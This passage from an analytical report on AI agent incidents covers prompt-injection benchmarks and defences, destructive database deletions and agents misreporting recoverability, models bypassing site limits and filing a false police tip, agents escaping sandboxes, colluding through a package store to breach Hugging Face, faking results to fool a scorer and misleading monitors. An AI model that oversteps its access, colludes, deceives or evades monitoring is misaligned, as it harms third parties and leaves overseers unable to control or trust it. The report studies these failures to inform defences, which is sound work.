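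The security company Gray Swan, which organised the competition, turned the most widely effective attacks into a benchmark. It measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of tries. Anthropic reports that for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the chance was 0.1% with one try and 1.0% with fifteen. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the chance with fifteen tries was 4.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% with fifteen tries, compared with 27.0% for the model's predecessor.

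Even the lowest of these rates matters when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of inboxes. Repeated attempts can also help the attacker. VentureBeat reported that in one screen-based test, attackers misled an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in 17.8% of first attempts. By the 200th attempt, they had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

The scores also depend on which attacks are in the benchmark. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after fifteen tries for Claude Opus 5 at its release. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%, after a benchmark update that added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The rate probably rose because the new attacks were harder for the model, not because the model had become weaker. Narisetty and colleagues cite a more drastic example, in which researchers tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences. Most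 of the defences had reported failure rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the tailored attacks.

Companies that use older or smaller models get less protection. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested 19 models of very different ages and sizes on long tasks such as repairing and deploying software. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, and in 41.9% for the worst model. On a harder subset, stricter written instructions cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but some models then did their legitimate work less well. Separate guard models, which screen text for attacks, left the rate at about 44%.

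Other defences do not rely on the model's judgement. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it. An ordinary program checks the labels before each action, much as Hardy's capabilities would have tied the compiler to the right file. According to Narisetty and colleagues, none of the attacks CaMeL was built to stop succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks. But the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without the defence, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which customers usually pay for. Developers also have to rebuild an agent to use CaMeL.

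Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It applies a form of least privilege by checking each tool call against rules about what the task allows. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such attack, so a more determined attacker might still get around it.

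Data-flow tracking can also fail through misconfiguration. It depends on people labeling data correctly, and a user who pastes in a stranger's text makes it look trustworthy. FIDES, one such system, treats unlabeled data as trusted. This default is insecure, like the missing passwords in early versions of Elasticsearch and Redis.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions is the most familiar safeguard. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to stop and ask cut its rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. The newer GPT-6 Astra's rate of harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not fall.

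These tests are only indirect evidence about injection, because most of the difficulty came from confusing situations rather than planted commands. OpenAI's policy is also a set of instructions to the model, so a misled model might not stop to ask the user. A fixed check outside the model would be more dependable, though it would not prevent what Shen and colleagues call "consent fatigue". Claude Code now relies less on the user's attention. In its default mode, one program looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The second program can be useful even without an attacker, since a destructive command does the same damage if the agent chose it by mistake.

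## Damage done by agents with no attacker present

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues studied had none.

### Why a spare permission is riskier with an agent

An ordinary cloud program runs the same code every day and never tries to use a permission that the code doesn't require. A permission it doesn't need therefore does no harm until an intruder uses it, as at Capital One.

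An agent chooses its own steps, so during ordinary work it may use a permission that the task doesn't require. The chance of this in any one task may be tiny, but it is more likely to happen at least once when a company runs agents all day.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an agent can delete a production database, and that it makes a destructive mistake in one task out of 5,000. Each task then has a 0.9998 chance of going well. If the tasks are independent, the chance that 10,000 of them all go well is 0.9998^10,000, or about 14%. The chance of at least one destructive mistake is the remainder:

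1 − (1 − 0.0002)^10,000 ≈ 86%

A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would reduce the chance of an agent deleting the database from 86% to about 18%. If the company then gave its agents ten times as much work, the chance would return to 86%. Removing the agents' ability to delete the database would reduce the chance to zero, however many tasks they did.

Failures on real tasks are not independent. Agents that run the same model with the same settings tend to fail in the same circumstances, so a company with a dangerous set-up might have several accidents in a month while another has none for years. An average accident rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular company's risk.

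The calculation also assumes that nobody catches the mistake in time. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect a model to MCP servers. Only 37.2% make a person approve a tool call before it runs. Some kind of log is kept by 90.8%, which can help an engineer explain a deletion afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

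### Two operator accidents from 2017

Accidents by engineers are a closer precedent for this kind of harm than cloud breaches, which need an intruder. In these accidents, the engineer is logged in legitimately, has permission to run the command and is doing routine maintenance when something goes wrong.

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, was trying to repair a standby database and mistakenly deleted a data directory on the main database server. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but by then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left, according to GitLab.

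GitLab's regular backups had been failing without anyone noticing. GitLab restored the site from a snapshot that the same engineer had taken by hand for unrelated work about six hours before the outage. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the loss of those six hours of data affected roughly 5,000 projects and 5,000 comments. GitLab then planned hourly snapshots, automatic tests of whether its backups could be restored, and command prompts that make it obvious which server an engineer is using.

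Four weeks later, an Amazon engineer was following an established procedure to take a few S3 servers offline. The engineer mistyped part of the command and removed far more servers than intended, including some that S3 needed to find and store files. S3 failed for about four hours in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, as did many websites that relied on it. Amazon changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and refuses to go below the minimum that a system needs.

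Amazon's engineers still needed to remove servers, so Amazon kept the permission and limited how much damage one bad command could do. GitLab mostly made mistakes easier to undo. Neither company relied on telling its engineers to be more careful. Both approaches work even if no one can predict who will make a mistake or why, so they suit agents as well as people.

### Replit and DataTalks.Club

The Replit deletion in July 2025 resembles the GitLab accident. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. Although he had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

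The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. A user who trusted the agent's claim might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the case showed that the lack of separation was the right error to fix. The written instruction to change nothing had not been enough to protect Lemkin's data.

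DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering, lost its database in early 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems to match a written plan. Grigorev had changed computers and left behind Terraform's "state file", which lists the systems it manages, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.

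Grigorev stopped the agent and asked it to remove the duplicates. After he supplied the old state file, the agent ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. By then, that list included the live course site. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS support found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later.

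Grigorev accepted much of the blame. He turned on AWS's deletion protection, which blocks attempts to delete a database. He also moved the state file to shared storage, kept backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and went back to reviewing and running destructive commands himself.

Both deletions are changed repeats, for the same reasons as the PocketOS deletion. An engineer could have made either mistake, but the agents acted faster, and their users had delegated the step where an engineer might have stopped to check.

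### 290 reports of misused files

Lemkin and Grigorev have large audiences, so their accidents became news. To find less famous cases, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub's issue pages. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm.

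The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. For the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, they recorded what the agent did and whether the user could recover. Overwriting or otherwise changing files was the most common problem (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%). In 42% of the reports, the damage reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

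In cases where the agent's reaction was reported, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. GitLab's engineer noticed the mistake almost at once, but an agent that does not notice may go on to do more damage. Users were better at noticing the harm, and 83% of those whose reaction was known saw it immediately.

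Among reports that covered recovery, 40% described a permanent loss of some or all of the data. In another 29%, users got their data back with considerable effort, and in 31% they recovered it easily, for example from saved versions of their code. Most of the deletions would count as changed repeats, because a separate backup would have restored the data.

Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports. In 130, the model took a wrong action, such as deleting files the user had asked it to archive. In 56, it failed to follow an instruction, and in half of those the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from during a long session. A better model alone would not fix that problem, because the instruction would still be missing from its input.

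Weak safeguards in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, more than the model's own errors did. Many coding agents check the text of a command before running it, but the text doesn't reliably show what the command will do to the user's files. Sandboxes limit the damage better, but they also block legitimate work, and users who get tired of the interruptions turn the sandboxes off.

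These reports, like the other incident collections, cannot show how often agents cause damage, and they mix real accidents with demonstrated attacks. But they too suggest that attackers are a minor cause of the damage.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy resembles GitLab's. They built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Holding back changes does not stop an agent from reading a secret and sending it elsewhere, so YoloFS also prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

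### Agents that work around a block

Sometimes an agent works around a restriction instead of stopping, which is how the PocketOS deletion began. Operator accidents are a weaker precedent for this behavior, because GitLab's engineer was not trying to get past a restriction. Unlike ordinary cloud programs, employees do get around rules that slow them down.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's own tests and daily work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but this is hard for outsiders to check because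 it left out the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

In the most telling example, reported in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police department's online form to send a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," although it had not seen anyone, and left the name and contact fields blank. The website accepts tips from the public, so the model did not need a stolen key or an excessive permission to send one.

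Anthropic responded by ending live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This restriction is strict and effective for tests, which can use copies of websites, but it would be unworkable for an agent whose job is to book travel or renew permits on real ones.

Whether the false tip counts as a changed repeat or as new therefore depends on the agent's job. If the agent only had to read web pages, the case would be a changed repeat, because a standard web proxy could have blocked all form submissions. If its job included filling in forms, the case would be new, because no setting was wrong and an access system would have had no reason to reject this form and accept the next.

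### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string of characters called a "flag". The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no internet access, but they shared one service, Artifactory, from which they could install software packages. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

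Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the package store, though nobody had assigned them to work together. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198.

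About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package store. They then found keys that Hugging Face users had left in public, and combined them with other previously unknown flaws to enter the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were.

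An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, accounted for the rest.

Accounts of the motive differ slightly. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags but believed a second check would read their records and disqualify anyone who had cheated. There was no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags, and attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

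The agents influenced each other much as planted text influences a model. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical", but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

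OpenAI missed several chances to stop this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store during training since May, and an internal team saw some of that activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store this way, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents' traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July, OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI then rebuilt the store and restarted the tests. It did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

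The independent investigation also has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, with access to about 1,300 transcripts. There was too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had faked, apparently to test ways of fooling the automated scorer. The broad course of events is still well established, because OpenAI's account and the board's own messages support it.

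### What stricter settings would have prevented

OpenAI's agents needed unknown flaws to carry out the intrusion, so a configuration error alone was not enough. But several ordinary weaknesses also made the intrusion possible or made it worse.

| Weakness | Stricter arrangement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The package store could reach the internet | Packages loaded in advance, with no outside connection | No route from the store to Hugging Face |
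| Agents from many separate runs shared one store | A separate store for each run | No message board in the store |
| Hugging Face users had left working keys in public | Keys that expire, or that their owners revoke | No ready-made access to users' accounts |
| Staff let a suspicious run continue | A rule to pause first and investigate afterwards | An earlier look at what the agents were doing |

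Closing the package store's connection to the internet would have mattered most. OpenAI had kept the sandboxes off the internet but let them reach the store, which was connected to it. Companies commonly use this arrangement, which is safe only as long as the service in between is secure. OpenAI has since removed the store from this part of its research systems and now blocks indirect routes to the internet for high-risk work.

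The Hugging Face incident is a changed repeat under the three-question test. Complete network isolation, which was available long before agents, would have kept these agents from reaching Hugging Face. An outside attacker might have exploited the same weaknesses, but the agents' cooperation has no close cloud precedent, because cloud programs that share a service do not recruit each other to attack a third company.

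Anthropic had a simpler version of the isolation problem. In four incidents it assessed in September 2026, security tests built by an outside partner were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been offline.

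The misconfiguration does not explain everything. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had trusted those statements too much. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real, and clearer evidence did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the researchers left no room for doubt. The internal research model involved in another incident, however, stopped when it realised that its target was real.

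A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separates the model's behaviour from the configuration more clearly. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access, as was normal in its security tests at the time, so there was no misconfiguration to correct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default. This will protect outsiders during tests but will not change what the model does when a customer connects it to the internet.

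All these tests asked a model to break into something, so they probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary work. OpenAI's public products also include protections that the tests lacked. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But that reduction depends partly on the model following written instructions, which the agents at Replit and PocketOS failed to do.

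A second model can also watch the agent's reasoning and raise an alarm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but it was not running them on these tests. Unlike a network block, a monitor can be misled by the reasoning it reads. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them too.

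## Recorded agent incidents sorted by cause

Individual cases such as the attack on Hugging Face show how agents can do damage, but not which causes are most common. Two catalogues from autumn 2026 contain enough incidents to sort by cause. Kumar and colleagues published one, the Agent Incident Registry, in September. Wang and colleagues published the other in November as part of ROGUE-AI, the project in which they rebuilt the Replit deletion and dozens of other incidents.

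### What each catalogue admits

Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate incidents from 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and the press. Merging duplicates left 487 records. They required each record to have a source they could open and a quotation from it. They recorded how an event became public separately from whether it hurt anyone, but the two are closely linked.

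| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse seen in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realised harm makes up 38% of the whole Registry, but that share depends mostly on how much researchers publish. If they had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, the share would have been about 24%, even though the agents in use would have been no safer.

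ROGUE-AI uses narrower inclusion criteria. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and could verify 244. They kept 199 in which an action the agent chose caused the harm. They left out cases where the vendor's own infrastructure failed, where a malicious owner got what they wanted from the agent, or where replicating the incident would require training a model. Of these 199 incidents, 72 caused harm in the wild, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 came from AI companies' own tests, and 10 were attack campaigns described in threat reports.

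The two catalogues differ on how often real harm involved an attacker. In ROGUE-AI, 86% of the incidents with harm in the wild had no attacker. The Registry has 81 records in which a generative system acted and a real party was harmed, and only 34 of those (42%) were safety failures without an adversary. The figures probably differ because the Registry also counts cases in which people use agents to attack others, while ROGUE-AI excludes them. The claim that most agent harm involves no attacker is therefore safest when limited to agents working for honest owners.

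### How ROGUE-AI tests a reported cause

Journalists usually attribute an agent accident to a specific cause, such as a shared database or a careless model, but they seldom test the explanation. Wang and colleagues test each explanation by building the situation offline twice, as they did for the Replit deletion. One version includes the suspected hazard, and the other is a matched control that keeps the task and removes only the hazard. For a prompt injection, the control replaces the planted text with neutral text of the same length.

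Each model runs several times in both versions. Ordinary code then inspects the files, payments or sent mail to decide whether harm occurred, because agents often misreport what they did. For a model M, the effect of a hazard H on the chance of harm h is:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The "do" means the researchers set the hazard themselves instead of observing where it occurred. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard (18%) and in 1 of 549 control runs (0.2%). The highest rate among the five models was 33% with the hazard, and none exceeded 1% without it. The control runs are needed to tell whether the hazard raised the rate of harm or the models cause harm just as often without it.

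Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, counting later attempts. In the main runs, at least one of the five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108, or 53%. Older or weaker models caused it in another 23. The harm occurred in 16 more after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the news report had left out.

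Wang and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of runs with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. Some agent hazards therefore cause harm less often as models improve, unlike an open storage bucket.

Even so, the situation affected harm far more than which of the five models was used. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, compared with 2% for differences between models. This supports the comparison with cloud misconfiguration, where the outcome depends on how the customer configured the service. The 2% would probably be higher if the test had included the older models that failed where these five did not.

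### What a warning can do

To find out why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most often, in which the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs. After each tool output, they then added a note naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database.

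The warning reduced harm for all five models. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs, while rates for the other models were as high as 62%. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm rates stayed between 83% and 98%. Stating the hazard without its consequence helped less than the full warning, and so did repeating the user's rule. This fits the recorded incidents in which agents deleted data despite clear written rules.

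A warning like this is of limited use because somebody must already know about the hazard to write it. A developer who knows that the tests drop the production database can point the tests at a different database instead. Warnings are more useful where the hazard has to stay, as when an agent's job includes deleting old files.

ROGUE-AI also gives some evidence on whether standard controls would have prevented the harm. About half of the replications included defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. With checks on the agent's tools, such as narrow credentials, lists of permitted actions and spending caps, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 runs (about 4%). When Wang and colleagues disguised the harmful action to get past such checks, harm occurred in 98 of 352 runs (28%). In an accident, nobody is trying to disguise the action, although an agent that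 works around a block may have much the same effect.

Asking a simulated user to confirm risky actions prevented all the harm in these tests. But GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without it, so the effect on task completion depends on how an agent handles waiting.

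### The nine causes

Wang and colleagues assign each incident one of nine causes. They count incidents of harm in the wild separately for only five causes, and the other four together account for the remaining nine incidents. The table applies the three-question test to the typical incident under each cause, so its verdicts may not fit every incident.

| Cause | All incidents | Harm in the wild | Configuration error enough? | Standard control would have stopped it? | Who turned it into harm? | Verdict |
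|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction: the agent follows planted text | 82 | 2 | No | Only if the agent had access it did not need | An outsider | New or changed repeat |
| Unchecked authority: it takes a high-impact step without a confirmation or limit | 27 | 21 | Usually | Usually | The agent | Changed repeat |
| Goal overreach: it leaves its assigned scope | 27 | 10 | Sometimes | Sometimes | The agent | New or changed repeat |
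| Wrong target: it acts on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 | Usually | Usually | The agent | Changed repeat |
| Untrusted component: a tool or package is malicious | 21 | – | No | Usually | An outsider | Changed repeat |
| Instruction disregard: it breaks a user's explicit rule | 8 | 7 | Sometimes | Sometimes | The agent | New or changed repeat |
| Fabrication: it states something false and someone relies on it | 6 | – | No | No | The agent | New |
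| Failure escalation: its recovery from an error causes the harm | 2 | – | Sometimes | Sometimes | The agent | New or changed repeat |
| Manipulation: someone talks it into the action | 1 | – | No | Probably not | An outsider | New |

Three of these causes have clear precedents. Unchecked authority, which includes the PixelLeak case, resembles the over-broad cloud role. Wrong target covers accidents such as the DataTalks.Club deletion, which resemble engineers' mistakes at GitLab and Amazon. Untrusted components continue a problem programmers already had with malicious packages. The three causes account for 73 of the 199 incidents, or 37%.

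That figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how much of the catalogue has a precedent. Only seven incidents, the fabrications and the one case of manipulation, look new regardless of the details. When a support agent invents a company policy, for example, no permission setting would have made its answer true. The other 119 incidents, or 60%, could be either new or changed repeats. For an incident caused by a planted instruction, the answer depends on whether the agent needed the access it misused, which a one-word label does not show.

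None of the nine causes is rated a plain repeat, mostly because ROGUE-AI includes only incidents in which the agent chose the harmful action.

### Demonstrated attacks and harm in the wild

The share of incidents with a precedent rises to 61% when the count includes only those that caused harm in the wild. Of these 72 incidents, wrong target accounts for 23 and unchecked authority for 21. Prompt injection, the largest cause in the full catalogue, accounts for only 2.

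Researchers produced most of the injection cases. Of the 89 attacks they demonstrated on real products, 76 were prompt injections. Researchers look for ways to attack a product, and a clever new attack is worth publishing, but they have little reason to demonstrate ordinary mistakes such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

Someone choosing what to fix first should give more weight to harm that has occurred in real deployments, but the small number of real injections does not prove that injection is a minor danger. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues point out in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and malicious packages. If those methods became harder to use, attackers might turn to injection.

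Current models also resist attacks that are already public. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt 12 published injection exploits, including EchoLeak, the five models tested caused harm in 2 of 180 runs. Malicious components led to harm much more often, in 49% to 73% of runs depending on the model. A user who installs a malicious tool has in effect told the agent to trust it, so a model's ability to ignore instructions from untrusted sources offers little protection.

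### Is a wrong target a cloud precedent?

The 61% depends on treating operator accidents as part of the cloud record. They happened on cloud systems, and the remedies, such as backups and separate environments, are standard in the cloud. But they were not breaches, and someone who read only about open buckets and stolen keys would not have learned to expect them. If the 23 wrong-target incidents count as operator accidents, only the 21 cases of unchecked authority (29% of the 72) still match the breach record.

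A company deciding which controls to install can use the 61% figure, because it doesn't matter to the company whether a control was designed to stop attackers or to prevent engineers' mistakes. The 29% figure is the better measure of how well breaches in particular predict agent failures.

Even the 21 cases of unchecked authority are weaker evidence than they seem. Wang and colleagues used this label only when no other cause fitted, and they define it as a high-impact action taken without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. Every incident with the label lacks some control by definition, so it is unsurprising that a control would have helped. In some cases the missing control may have been a manager's approval, which organizations used long before cloud permissions existed.

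The labelling can also undercount configuration errors. When a report names several causes, the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database with a key it should never have had, they label the incident "wrong target" and don't count the key as a cause. The record may therefore resemble the history of cloud breaches more than the labels suggest.

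### The exposures that ROGUE-AI leaves out

ROGUE-AI's admission rule makes sense for a project that tests models' decisions, but it excludes the failures that most resemble cloud breaches. An agent makes no decision when a stranger copies data from its server, which has no login, or when a thief uses a key from a public file.

The Registry contains some of what is missing. Kumar and colleagues count 69 records in which an AI system was the target and did not itself act, 29 of which involved realised harm. One record concerns 11,908 leaked credentials that still worked when researchers tried them. The Registry counts it as realised harm because vendors then had to replace or revoke keys.

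Some cases fall between the two kinds. MSSP Alert describes a theft from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A faulty login check had left a researcher's own agent set-up exposed, and intruders got the agent to reveal a key, then spent METR's model credits for three weeks. The agent gave away the key, but the exposed set-up let the intruders reach the agent.

If all 29 harmful cases with AI as the target were cloud-style breaches, adding them to ROGUE-AI's 72 incidents would raise the share that matches the breach record from 21 of 72 (29%) to 50 of 101 (50%). This overstates the effect, since some of the 29 were probably something else and the Registry covers a longer period. But the choice of which incidents to include can change that share by about as much as the choice of where to put operator accidents.

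### Three other collections

Other researchers have used different rules and found different mixes of causes. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data-security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports and verified 344 that were relevant to businesses. In 188 of those (55%), an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved.

That percentage is not directly comparable with ROGUE-AI's 86%, because Halamish and Tokarev's examples of damage done by agents include an ordinary misconfiguration, in which a home-repair company's AI support service kept customer records in a publicly accessible database. Some of their numbers are also inconsistent. The three main categories add up to 218 incidents instead of 188, and the text and the chart give different counts for deletions and financial losses. The study is good evidence that accidental deletions are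 common among reported cases, but its exact percentages deserve little weight.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 issues that programmers had filed on the GitHub pages of coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity. The three most common types were breaking the user's constraints, carrying out destructive operations (134 cases) and getting around access controls (100).

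Broken instructions are among the leading complaints on GitHub but make up only 4% of ROGUE-AI's incidents. A programmer who files a complaint knows which instruction the agent ignored, while a news report may cover only the lost data. Al Hasan and Biswas also give some failures several labels, so a deletion that broke a rule counts under both headings, whereas each ROGUE-AI incident has only one label.

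METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. A Claude model scores how far each agent overreached and how much it deceived. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests and 21 from documents that Anthropic published about its models. A company that discloses more will have more entries on such a list, whether or not its agents behave worse.

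### Incidents that nobody reports

All these collections include only harm that somebody noticed and made public. People will probably notice within minutes if an agent deletes a live database, but they may not if it enters wrong figures in a report. Agents' own reports are little help. When Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in Wang and colleagues' replications, its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 runs.

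Incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and the kinds of harm that journalists cover, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of corporate disclosures. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns on its website that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Enkrypt AI sells security products for agents, so the registry's compilers have a commercial interest in the subject.

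Existing incident databases overlap only partly. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two large public repositories. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six appeared in both. The researchers then collected 695 relevant incidents from the two repositories. When they checked a sample of the entries their search had excluded, 8.2% also qualified, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 relevant incidents.

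Records of cloud and other computer breaches are also incomplete, which limits any comparison with agent incidents. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, cite an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public. Even breaches that companies report under legal duties can still be missing from the databases researchers use. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) examined breach notices filed with Maine and New Hampshire and found that 1,372 of 2,298 breaches were missing from the main database it used.

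Ali and Hicks found a similar gap in Britain, where operators of essential services must report serious disruptions. In response to their requests, regulators disclosed 30 cyber incidents for 2024, while the National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 significant ones in its 2024 reporting year. The counts differ in scope and cover slightly different periods, so under-reporting may not explain the whole difference.

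Growth in the counts is also hard to interpret because there is no denominator, such as the number of agents in use. In ROGUE-AI, eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them for more work, and journalists had learned to look for such stories. The catalogue does not contain enough information to separate these explanations.

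### Labels assigned by models

Assigning a cause to an incident requires judgement, and language models made most of those judgements in ROGUE-AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled each incident separately, and GPT-5.6-luna chose the cause for the 134 of the 253 incidents on which they disagreed. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with the cause in all of them. In the Registry, which relied more on people, a rule engine and a curator classified the records and a second person reviewed them. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the review does not measure how often two people would agree independently.

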